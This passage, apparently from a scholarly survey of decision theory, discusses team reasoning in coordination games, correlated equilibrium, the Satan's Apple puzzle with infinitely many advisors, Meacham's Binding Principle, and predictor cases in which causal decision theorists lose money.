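People also don't simply choose whatever catches the eye. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to choose 1, although 1 was not the most common choice when they could name any number. In another game, players chose from three identical tens and a nine, and won the number they chose if they both picked the same item. Most often, they chose the nine. Because the tens were identical, two people who both chose a ten would match only a third of the time, winning 3.33 on average. The players seem to have looked for a method that would work if both of them used it.

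You could also start by assuming that, since you have no idea what your partner will do, he is equally likely to choose either option. High is then worth $5 and Low $0.50. Gold and Colman call this argument fallacious because, if it were sound, your partner would reason the same way and be certain to choose High, which contradicts the even odds. But the contradiction affects only the starting assumption, and correcting it strengthens the case for High. Brian Skyrms has modelled players who treat the result of each round of thinking as new information, and for such players the even odds are only a starting point. The more serious weakness is that someone who started with a q of 0.05 would reach Low by the same reasoning.

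#### Team reasoning

A more radical proposal is *team reasoning*, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately, as Gold recounts in *Team Reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. *Theories of Team Agency* treats this as an explicit form of inference, with premises about the situation and what the agents are trying to achieve. In Hi-Lo, the reasoning could run: we are a pair, we want the pair to do as well as possible, and both choosing High is the one best combination, so each of us should choose High. None of these premises is a prediction of the partner's move, so the reasoning is not circular.

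Team reasoning differs from altruism. If the players in Gallow's version of the prisoner's dilemma each cared equally about both people's money, a lone cooperator would value her outcome at $55, the average of $0 and $110. Cooperating would then be worth $100 instead of $55 if the other player cooperates, and $55 instead of $10 if he defects, so it would dominate defecting. In Hi-Lo, equal concern changes nothing, because both players already receive the same amount in every cell. In the stag hunt, it lowers the required q from 7/8 to 3/8 but leaves hunting hare as an equilibrium. Gold and Colman conclude that the players need to choose as a team as well as change what they want.

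They add that team reasoning recommends High if the players have common knowledge that both are using it. That is a large condition for two people in separate rooms. Bacharach relaxed it by introducing a probability, ω, that any given player thinks as a member of the team. Suppose the team cares about the sum of the payoffs, and anyone who does not think as a member hunts hare. A plan on which members hunt stag then yields 18 if both players are members, 8 if one is and 14 if neither is. Its expected value is

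18ω² + 8 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)² = 14 + 16ω² − 12ω

which exceeds the 14 that two hare hunters are sure of when ω is above 3/4. At an ω of 0.8, a member should hunt stag, though stag is worth 7.2 to her personally and hare 7.8.

Bacharach accepted such sacrifices because a team reasoner's concern is how the team does. In Gallow's dilemma, a lone cooperator raises the pair's total from $20 to $110 but gets nothing herself, so a team reasoner who cares about the total cooperates even with a partner she knows will defect. Sugden thought that people should join in only if everyone benefits and each has some assurance that the others will do their part. This protects the cooperator, but she again needs evidence about what her partner will do. In the latest version of Sugden's theory, a convention of both choosing Low can also count as a team solution, because it still gives each player more than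 he could guarantee himself alone.

It is also unclear why anyone should think as a member of a team. Bacharach considered it a matter of psychology. Sugden held that instrumental rationality cannot assess the choice, because goals always belong to some agent and one must first say which agent is choosing. Susan Hurley hoped for a rational argument, and pointed out that an individual can see that her group could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Gold and Colman reply that Hurley's point relies on the individual's goals, and whether those goals come first is part of the question. They doubt that any argument from instrumental rationality will work, and look to morality instead. Thinking as a member of the team also cannot make your partner do the same, and if he chooses Low, your choice of High earns the team nothing.

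#### Regan's two steps

Moral philosophers face the same problem, because Hi-Lo remains hard even if both players are perfect utilitarians. Act utilitarianism tells each person to do whatever has the best consequences given what others do, so two people who both choose Low have each complied. Telling everyone to do their part in the best possible pattern does not help either, because you would then choose High even if your partner were certain to choose Low.

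Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, looked for a theory that avoids both faults. On his proposal, you identify the people who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, then play your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Two cooperators choose High. If your partner is not a cooperator and has settled on Low, you choose Low too and save the dollar. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains this last case with a similar example.

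The first step, finding out who is willing to cooperate, is the hard one for people who cannot confer. A willing cooperator presumably follows the same two steps, so each partner has to find out whether the other is finding out the same thing about her. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that Regan dealt only with "fully objective" theories, on which your obligations depend on your situation and not on your possibly mistaken beliefs about it. Regan's theory therefore specifies what two partners ought to do if both are in fact cooperators, but not how confident a partner in a closed room must be that the other is one. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, concludes instead that utilitarians need both individual reasons and team reasons, and that neither can be reduced to the other.

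### A test of team reasoning

So many theories recommend High that watching people play Hi-Lo can't show which of them is right. Bardsley and Ule used a game in which team reasoning and the best reply to a random partner recommend different choices. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount. If they differ, each loses the larger of the two. The best combination is a pair of tens, but against a partner who picks at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2.

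Forty-four people in Amsterdam played the game once with a human partner and once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random. When the human partner chose freely, 64% of players chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. Only 14% chose 10 when the partner's number was random. Players were poor at working out the best reply to a random number, since their most common choice in that condition was 1, which is slightly worse than 2. But the difference between the two conditions suggests that they probably weren't treating human partners as random.

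Ten might simply be an attractive number, so Bardsley and Ule ran three further games with 90 new players. They changed the prizes so that the best match was 7, 8 or 5, and made it harder to work out which number that was. In each game, between 46% and 50% of players chose the best match. Some players seemed more cautious with a human partner. Of the 35 who changed their number when the partner was a computer programmed to pick the best match, 26 had chosen a lower number with a human. Earlier results were more mixed. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reported two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning. The other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, which holds that people respond to partners they assume think less deeply than they do.

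Bardsley and Ule's test does not rule out evidential reasoning. Someone who thinks her partner will match her more than half the time, whatever she picks, should also choose the number with the largest prize in the first game. If m is the chance of a match, choosing 10 is worth 10(2m − 1), and no number n can be worth more than n(2m − 1), because a mismatch loses at least n. Another rival, "strong Stackelberg reasoning", makes the same prediction. A player who reasons this way chooses as though her partner could foresee her move and would reply in his own interest, much as though he were Newcomb's predictor. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* found signs that some players reason like this, or in an equivalent way, in a range of games with three options each.

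### When likeness hurts

Team reasoning works best when one combination is clearly best for everyone. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory is too permissive in other games, since one can invent a team goal to justify any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off. One of its examples is a game with two unequal outcomes, where only an even mixture of the two seems acceptable. The likeness between players that helped them in Hi-Lo is a disadvantage in games like this.

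Suppose two drivers meet at a bridge that is wide enough for one car:

| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| You go | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

The drivers should do different things, but two exact copies cannot if each has to choose by the same reasoning. Either both wait and get 0, or both go and crash, for −10. EDT therefore recommends waiting.

They can do better by choosing at random, provided that each uses a separate coin or die. If both go with probability p, each can expect

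4p(1 − p) + 1(1 − p)p − 10p² = 5p − 15p²

which is greatest when p is 1/6. Each driver could roll a die and go only on a six, for an average of 5/12, or about 0.42.

This plan isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the other driver goes with probability 1/6, going is worth 4 × 5/6 − 10 × 1/6, or about 1.67, and waiting is worth only about 0.17. A causal theorist who expects the other driver to keep to the plan will therefore ignore her die and go. An evidential theorist who regards the other driver as her copy will keep to the plan. If she goes despite rolling a three, she should expect her copy to go whatever number the copy rolls, which makes a crash certain.

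In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with the probability p that leaves the other with no preference between waiting and going. Waiting is worth p and going is worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, and these are equal when p is 4/15. Each driver's expected payoff is then also 4/15, or about 0.27. Two causal theorists in this equilibrium therefore go more often than is good for them, and they crash in about 7% of their encounters, compared with about 3% under the other plan.

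The drivers need something that makes their moves differ. Suppose both can see the same coin and know that heads means the northbound driver goes and tails means the southbound driver does. They never crash and never both wait, so each averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, six times the most they can average by rolling private dice. A coin alone would not be enough if the drivers could not tell their positions apart. Since they can, they could also drop the coin and always let the northbound driver go, but then the same driver would get the 4 every time.

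Nobody has to bind the drivers to this arrangement. The driver whose turn it is gets 4 by going and 0 by waiting. The other gets 1 by waiting, and would get −10 by going. Aumann generalised the idea in 1974 as *correlated equilibrium*. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of moves from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player his own part in it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. In symbols, for each move a that the mediator sometimes recommends to you, and each alternative a′,

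Σ P(s | a) × [pay(a, s) − pay(a′, s)] ≥ 0

where s runs over the other players' moves and P(s | a) is the probability that the mediator recommended s to them, given that he recommended a to you.

A causal theorist can accept the conditional probability, even though it looks evidential, because you condition on a recommendation you have already received, not on the choice you are about to make. When you consider disobeying, you hold the other players' moves fixed.

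No mediator can bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between players who are free to disobey him. When he recommends cooperation to you, you gain by defecting instead, even if the other player is certain to cooperate, because defection dominates. In a correlated equilibrium neither player can gain by disobeying, so the mediator never recommends cooperation to either player, and both defect.

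Correlation between the players' moves is thus not enough to support cooperation. In the mediator's most favourable case, both prisoners always cooperate, so their moves match perfectly. Defection is still attractive on the assumption that the other player would cooperate even if you disobeyed the mediator. An evidential theorist need not accept that assumption if she takes her own disobedience as a sign that the other player will disobey too. Dependency equilibrium, a different notion, does not require the assumption.

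## Eve's advisors, who share one aim and ruin her

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a case in which infinitely many advisors, all acting for Eve's sake, each choose the dominant option and together ruin her. Partners in Hi-Lo can fail because each has to guess what the other will do. Eve's advisors fail even though each has a dominant option and so doesn't need to guess.

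### Satan's Apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever pieces she likes. If she takes only finitely many, nothing bad happens. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she keeps the pieces she took.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns values to the outcomes in the story. The first piece, half the apple, is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Expulsion is worth −10. Taking only the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9, nine less than taking none.

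Satan advises Eve to consider the pieces one at a time, starting with piece 1. Write x for what she gets from the other pieces she takes:

| | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Eve takes piece 1 | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| Eve refuses piece 1 | x | x − 10 |

Taking piece 1 is better than refusing it by 1/2 in both columns, so taking it dominates. The same argument works for every later piece, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

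Suppose first that Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, by handing Satan a list of every piece she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's reasoning then fails. A best list would have to include piece 1, since adding it would improve any list without it, but no list is best. The first ten pieces are worth 1023/1024, the first eleven are worth 2047/2048, and so on. The only list that Eve can't improve by adding a piece is the one that contains them all, which is worse than an empty list.

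The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares decisions of this kind to owning a bottle of wine that improves forever. Whenever you open it, you would have done better to wait, but never opening it is worst of all. The encyclopedia calls this feature "discontinuity at infinity", a term from Bartha, Barker and Hájek. A series of ever better choices converges on a choice worth much less than the value the series approaches. In Eve's case the values approach 1, but the choice at the limit is worth −9.

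If Eve decides all at once, her choice is awkward but not a serious problem. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest she take some very large finite number of pieces. Meacham adjusts decision theory so that, when no option is best, she may choose any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit.

### Deciding piece by piece

In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one after another. Meacham has him offer the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered all of them within two minutes. (With a slower timetable, Eve could go on eating forever without ever having eaten infinitely many pieces. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan’s Apple*, points out that this escape is not always available. In a similar puzzle, St Peter grants you one day in heaven for every tick you make in a notebook, but you have to make the ticks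 in hell.)

If Eve can bind herself, she is back to choosing a complete list. If she can't, her decision about piece 1 depends on how she expects it to affect her later decisions. Suppose she thinks that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all. She should refuse, because 0 is better than −9.

Such an influence would have to be extraordinarily reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. Suppose that refusing piece 1 left Eve with an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece. Because the pieces never run out, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. A method of binding with the same chance of failing at each piece would be equally useless.

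Arntzenius and colleagues focus mainly on the "no influence" case, in which Eve is always certain that her present choice will not affect any later one. She can then treat her other choices as fixed, as in Satan's table, and CDT requires her to take every piece. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces does not help, because when she gets there the next piece is still worth having and nothing holds her to her resolution. They accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. Meacham adds that EDT leads to the same result if she also regards her choices as evidentially independent of one another.

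Eve still takes the whole apple if she compares whole plans. Rubio discusses a weaker rule than dominance, on which you should not make a choice if some alternative belongs to a plan that is better than every plan containing that choice. With Meacham's numbers, each piece is worth as much as all the later ones put together, so taking piece 37 and then stopping is better than any plan that leaves out piece 37 and takes finitely many later pieces. The same is true of every other piece, so the weaker rule also rules out refusing any of them.

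### Infinitely many advisors

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make their conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors. Each advisor sits in a separate cubicle and decides about one piece. They all decide simultaneously, and each cares only about Eve's interests.

Advisor 37 is certain that his decision will not influence anyone else's. If finitely many of the others say "take it", his piece gives Eve slightly more apple and does no harm. If infinitely many do, she will lose the Garden whatever he says, but his piece still gives her slightly more apple. The gain is only about seven trillionths of a unit, but saying "take it" has no downside, so CDT requires him to say it. The same is true of every other advisor, so they all say "take it" and Eve ends up with −9.

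This is a common-interest game, and its only Nash equilibrium is for every advisor to say "take it". In any other combination, at least one advisor refuses, and Eve would gain if he alone switched to "take it". Mutual trust would be enough in Hi-Lo, but it doesn't help here, because an advisor who is certain that all the others will refuse has the same reason to say "take it" as one who expects them all to say it.

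Team reasoning faces a different obstacle, because there is no best combination for the advisors to play their parts in. They could settle for a good one, such as taking the first twenty pieces, without having to agree on the exact number. Suppose each advisor picks his own cut-off and says "take it" only if the number of his piece does not exceed it. If every cut-off has the same probability distribution, with an average of 20, the expected number of pieces taken is also 20, and Eve almost certainly stays in the Garden. A causal theorist among them would still say "take it", whatever cut-off he had picked.

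Advisor 37 may think that the others are like him. If so, his refusal would make him more confident that they refuse too, which an evidential theorist counts in favour of refusing. Suppose for simplicity that the others either all take or all refuse. Their refusing instead of taking gains Eve just over 9 (b), and his own refusal loses her 1/2³⁷ (c). EDT recommends refusing if d × b exceeds c, where d is the dependence between his choice and theirs. For Advisor 37, this holds once d is above one in a trillion. Advisor 1 controls half the apple, so for him d would have to exceed 0.5/9.5, or about 0.05.

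These thresholds are tiny, but they depend on the other advisors acting as a block. Dreier's point about unreliable influence also applies to unreliable likeness between advisors. If each advisor independently had a one in ten million chance of saying "take it" by mistake, infinitely many would do so. Advisor 37's refusal would then be no evidence that Eve was safe, and EDT would recommend that he take the piece as well. If the advisors are alike enough to save her, they all refuse and she goes hungry.

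Arntzenius and colleagues reject the evidential reason in one sentence, saying that as causal decision theorists they "cannot condone this reasoning". They offer no new argument against it, so the passage will not persuade anyone who favours EDT. An evidential theorist can cite the case in support of her own view, since advisors who reason as she does keep Eve in the Garden. The causal theorist can give the reply Lewis gave about twins, which here is that each refusal deprived Eve of a piece of apple and gained her nothing.

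### Why a finite group is safe

This could not happen with finitely many advisors. Suppose that finitely many players rank all outcomes the same way, and that each has a dominant option, one that does better by that ranking whatever the others do. From any combination of choices, the players who have not chosen their dominant options can switch to them one at a time. Each switch improves the outcome, and after the last one everyone has chosen the dominant option. Since this works from any starting combination, the combination of dominant options is best for all.

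Arntzenius and colleagues reach the same result with an example about clothes. Suppose your green pants go better than any other pants with whatever else you might wear. If you have finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green pants, because otherwise you could improve it by changing into them.

The switching argument never reaches the combination in which all of Eve's advisors say "take it". If they all start by refusing and switch to "take it" in order, the value to Eve rises from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. But after any finite number of switches, infinitely many advisors are still refusing.

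The trap doesn't work with a finite apple. Suppose there are 100 pieces and Eve must leave the Garden if she takes more than 50. Saying "take it" is no longer dominant for advisor 37, because if exactly 50 others have said it, his piece gets her expelled. In any finite version some piece can cross the threshold, but no piece of Satan's apple can, because adding one to a finite number never makes it infinite.

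#### The commons

If dominant choices ruin a finite group whose members have no private information, the members' interests must conflict. A common pasture is the standard example. Suppose 20 herders share one, and each can add a cow. The cow earns its owner $10 but eats grass worth $1 to each of the 20, including the owner. Adding a cow therefore leaves a herder $9 better off, whatever the others do. If all 20 add a cow, each gains $10 and loses $20, and so ends up $10 worse off than if nobody had.

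Each cow gives its owner $9 at a cost of $19 to the others. As in the prisoner's dilemma, caring equally about everyone's money would solve the problem, because each herder would count a cow as a $10 loss. But Eve's advisors already share one aim, and nobody loses anything when one of them says "take it". (Gallow applies the comparison with a commons to the successive choices of one person.) Making the stakes moral doesn't help the advisors either. In a version by Rubio, Satan releases one person from unjust damnation for every piece Eve takes, but nobody if she takes them all.

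The remedies differ as well. A reliable fine of more than $9 would keep every cow off the pasture. A contract that bound the first billion advisors to refuse would deprive Eve of nearly all the apple without saving her, because infinitely many others would still say "take it". A contract would protect her only if it bound all but finitely many advisors.

#### Two friends and two tickets

Another of Arntzenius and colleagues' puzzles shows a limit of the proof for finite groups. Two lottery tickets, A and B, are each worth a power of two in dollars. Given the value of either ticket, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that a $1 ticket always goes with a $2 ticket. Two friends in separate rooms have agreed to split their net gains equally. One learns the value of A and may pay a cent to have the value of B minus the value of A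 added to her account. The other learns the value of B and may pay a cent to have the value of A minus the value of B added to hers.

A friend who sees that her ticket is worth $4 expects the other ticket to be worth 3/7 × 8 + 4/7 × 2, or about $4.57. Paying a cent to receive the difference is a good deal for the pair, whatever her friend does. But her friend reasons the same way about the other ticket, so both pay. The differences cancel out, and the pair is certain to lose two cents.

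The two players want the same thing, but each knows something the other does not, and the tickets have infinitely many possible values. The average value of each ticket is also infinite. So before anyone looks at a ticket, there is no definite answer to whether always paying would improve the pair's prospects, and the first step of the proof fails. If there were a largest prize, a friend who saw it would know that the other ticket was worth less, and she would keep her cent.

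Suppose the friends talk after each has seen her ticket. They don't reveal the tickets' values, but they agree that neither will pay. If they follow CDT and don't value keeping agreements for its own sake, both will pay anyway. They could avoid the loss by binding themselves beforehand.

### Punished for being unable to bind

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from cases like these that rational people who cannot bind themselves are liable to suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". People have long known that binding helps those who expect temptation to distort their values, as Ulysses did when he sailed toward the Sirens. Eve needs to bind herself just as much, even though her values never change and she makes no mistakes.

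One could object that Eve's choices are irrational as a sequence, even if each is rational by itself. Arntzenius and colleagues answer that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, and that a standard which applied only to whole sequences would give nobody a reason to do anything. They discuss Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this would have made winning more likely, they think he was irrational not to form it. If he could not have formed it, they find no fault with him. Those who accept standards for whole sequences can disagree, and Stalnaker has analysed a different game that way.

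The objection is harder to make against the advisors, because none of them makes the whole set of choices. Arntzenius and colleagues also show that infinite groups can produce gains as puzzling as Eve's loss. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a line, and each gives the friend before him as many dollars as his own number, then everyone ends up a dollar richer at no one's expense. Friend 5, for example, gives away $5 and receives $6. That such a gain is possible makes it less surprising that Eve can be ruined even though no one gave her bad advice.

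### Meacham's Binding Principle

Meacham states the assumption behind this defence as a general rule, the *Binding Principle*. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Elga pointed out to him that the principle needs a restriction. Otherwise it would protect a rule requiring people to do as well as possible if they could bind themselves and as badly as possible if they could not. One remedy is to apply the principle only to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, values and options.

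Saying that Eve can bind herself could mean that she has extra *acts* or extra *willpower*. With extra acts, she can respond to each of Satan's offers by taking the piece, refusing it, or doing something that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan. With extra willpower, she always carries out whatever she has planned. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra acts, because willpower would not help someone who follows CDT. A plan that conforms to CDT has her take every piece, and she is no longer following CDT if she carries out a plan that violates it.

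The principle has a consequence that causal theorists may not welcome. They often answer the argument that one-boxers end up rich with cases in which evidential theorists end up poor. In one case from Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7, while a causal theorist, who ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees, can expect to win $7.

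Under the Binding Principle this is no objection to EDT, because an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any prediction. But if somebody fills Newcomb's boxes before the chooser is born, a causal theorist gets only the thousand even if she can bind herself, since nothing she does can affect the prediction. Her poor result would therefore still be an objection to CDT under the principle.

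Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. A man must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. If the man follows CDT, the other city looks better as soon as he leans toward one. Some defenders of CDT reply that the trouble disappears if he can perform a *mixed act*, such as letting a coin decide. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of surviving. Meacham objects that a man with an unpredictable coin faces a different decision from a man without one, so a good result in his case does not excuse a bad result in the other. Likewise, Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but she would then be in a different situation. Omniscience would also help her, but nobody would ignore a theory's bad results just because omniscient people avoid them.

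He does accept a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a fault in any one rule. This principle does not save standard decision theory, because some rules avoid Eve's expulsion without binding. One of them is his own, which permits people to act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. He concludes that her ruin counts against the standard theory, though that theory may still be the best overall.

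Meacham seems right that Eve's inability to bind herself is part of her situation and does not excuse what a theory recommends in it. But Arntzenius and colleagues can give up the principle and keep their verdict. They argue that Eve should take each piece because doing so leaves her better off whatever else happens, and that argument does not involve binding. They can add that if Eve refuses the next piece in the no-influence case, she gives up something she wants without making her later choices any safer.

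The advisors make this reply stronger. If advisor 37 alone follows a rule that tells him to refuse, Eve still loses the Garden and gets slightly less apple. Nothing he can do would keep her there, so even Meacham's weaker principle gives no reason to criticise the advice he got from CDT. A better result was available only to the advisors as a group. Meacham could answer that we should judge a decision theory by what happens when everyone follows it, and he suggests in a footnote how his own rule might extend to many agents. A causal theorist will ask why the result of everyone following a theory should matter to someone who cannot affect which theory the others follow.

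### Changing expectations during deliberation

Another proposal lets Eve's expectations about her own behaviour change as she deliberates, which would save her without binding her. It works most easily in a simplified version of the puzzle, where she loses the Garden only if she takes every piece and Satan stops making offers once she refuses one. In this version, a single refusal guarantees that she stays.

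Suppose Eve initially thinks there is a 1% chance she will take the whole apple. When Satan offers the fifth piece, she already has 15/16 of it, so continuing can gain her at most another 1/16, while the chance of expulsion is at least 1%, an expected loss of at least 0.1. She therefore refuses the fifth piece, if she has not stopped already. If the initial chance were smaller, she would still stop, only later, because the remaining apple shrinks toward nothing while the chance that she will take all of it never falls as long as she keeps taking pieces.

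But Eve can foresee this. Once she is sure she will stop by the fifth piece, she assigns zero probability to taking the whole apple, so the fifth piece looks safe, and so does every other. In a fuller model, she keeps revising the probability that she would take each piece if she got that far, raising it when taking has the higher expected value and lowering it when refusing does. Her deliberation can settle only when all these probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. In some of these outcomes, she is sure to stop after a certain number of pieces, and she keeps the Garden.

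But she stays there only because the rule for revising probabilities never changes one that is exactly 0 or 1. In every resting state, she is certain of something that she has reason to revise. If there are infinitely many pieces that she is sure she would refuse, she could safely take any one of them, so she has no reason to refuse it. If she is sure that she would take every piece from some point on, refusing any of those would be better.

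The proposal does not help the advisors. Each decides only once, and one advisor's refusal does not stop the other offers. Advisor 37's piece is worth the same to Eve whatever probability he assigns to the others' decisions, so under CDT no change in his expectations could give him a reason to refuse it.

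## One person who pays to change her own choice

It took infinitely many decisions to ruin Eve, but a causal theorist can needlessly lose money in just two if a predictor is involved. Critics of CDT already had a simpler complaint, that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who take both.

### Why one-boxers are richer

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two people who face the million-dollar version every month and forget each round before the next. With a 90% reliable predictor, the one who always takes only the closed box makes $900,000 a month on average, and the one who always takes both makes $101,000. One-boxers argue that if taking both were the rational choice, two-boxers would not end up poorer.

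Causal theorists deny that the choice with the highest average return is always the rational one, so Wells puts the argument as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers do better, and the best explanation is that they choose better.

Causal theorists say instead that one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more. Suppose an observer puts the million in the closed box for people with blue eyes and leaves the box empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed man who takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, and a green-eyed man who takes both gets $1,000. The blue-eyed man is much richer, even though he left $1,000 behind and the green-eyed man did as well as he could.

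Wells thinks that earnings reflect on people's choices only when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and you may either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who pay lose $2,000 a round on average, and people who don't pay gain $1,000. Both groups have the same opportunities, so the payers' losses reflect badly on their choice to pay.

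The comparison with eye colour is inexact. A man who knows the colour of his eyes learns nothing about the closed box from his own choice, so even under EDT he should take both boxes. Newcomb's predictor rewards a way of choosing, which one-boxers can argue is a better sign of rationality than blue eyes. Causal theorists again reply that a disposition can be worth having even if the act it produces is irrational.

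Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against the reply. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord, but a hidden bystander would have made him do it if he had been about to do otherwise. Philosophers who use such cases typically think the bystander deprives the man of opportunities. Ahmed argues that anyone who thinks this cannot also defend two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to make more.

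### Sixty dollars for a free box

Gallow describes a case, Utility Cycle, in which causal theorists do badly and cannot blame their opportunities. There are three closed boxes, and you may take one. Negative amounts are bills that you have to pay:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
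| You take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected that choice and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The game is like rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who usually makes the same move as you. An evidential theorist values each box at 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, so she doesn't mind which she gets.

A causal theorist needs the plain probability of each forecast, and that depends on how likely she thinks she is to take each box. Call these probabilities a, b and c. The probability that the predictor expected A is 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c. Since a, b and c add up to 1, this equals 0.1 + 0.7a, and the same holds for B and C. Multiplying by the payoffs gives

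U(A) = 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

Now suppose that an assistant fetches the box for you, and that the forecast is about which box the assistant will finally take. You ask for A. The assistant says that C is no longer available, but that you may have B instead of A for $60. You are now certain not to get C, so c is 0 and b is 1 − a. The values become

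U(keep A) = 70(0 − b) = 70a − 70

U(pay and switch to B) = 70(a − 0) − 60 = 70a − 60

Switching is worth $10 more than not switching for every value of a, so CDT requires you to pay $60 for a box you could have had for free a moment earlier.

Switching from A to B looks attractive because C is no longer available. B pays $100 more than A if the predictor expected A or B, and $200 less if it expected C. There is now only a 10% chance that it expected C, so switching seems to gain an average of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. If you thought at the start that you were equally likely to take any of the three boxes, the chance that it expected C was one in three, and the expected gain was zero.

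Knowing about the offer in advance does not help. If you ask for B first, the assistant will offer you C for $60, and if you ask for C, it will offer you A. The boxes are symmetrical, so you will pay whichever box you ask for first. The box you end up with has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of containing $100 and a 10% chance of containing a bill charging you $100. Its average value is zero, so you lose $60 a round on average.

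Someone who follows CDT can't say she had fewer opportunities than a person who is indifferent between the boxes. That person faces the same predictor, which fills the boxes by the same rule, but she refuses to pay for a switch and breaks even on average. Whatever the boxes contain, asking for B and keeping it leaves you $60 richer than asking for A and paying to switch to B. This comparison holds the contents fixed, as does the causal argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

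A causal theorist will even pay to change the order in which the boxes are offered. Suppose you are a causal theorist and must accept or refuse one box before choosing between the other two. If A comes first, you take it, because you foresee that you would otherwise choose C, and you prefer A to C. If B comes first, you take it, because you foresee that you would otherwise choose A, and you prefer B to A. You will therefore pay $60 to be offered B first instead of A.

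### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, designed a sale at which a causal theorist loses money on average in a single decision. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, so the box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, and he loses 25 cents on average.

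Under CDT, he should still buy a box. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains money, so the buyer's probabilities of finding money in the two boxes add up to at least 1. He must therefore think at least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more of containing money, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

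A causal theorist can object that the average loss is an evidential calculation, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision that makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box, and on Monday he expects, as an onlooker would, that the purchase will lose him 25 cents on average. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

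The seller does not need to predict very well. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, a causal theorist still values one box at $1.05 or more, but she makes about 5 cents on each sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock, paper, scissors program that, after about 2.2 million rounds against human players, had won 61% more than it had lost. A buyer who secretly tosses a coin would defeat the original scheme, but a seller who can see him toss it could respond by emptying the boxes.

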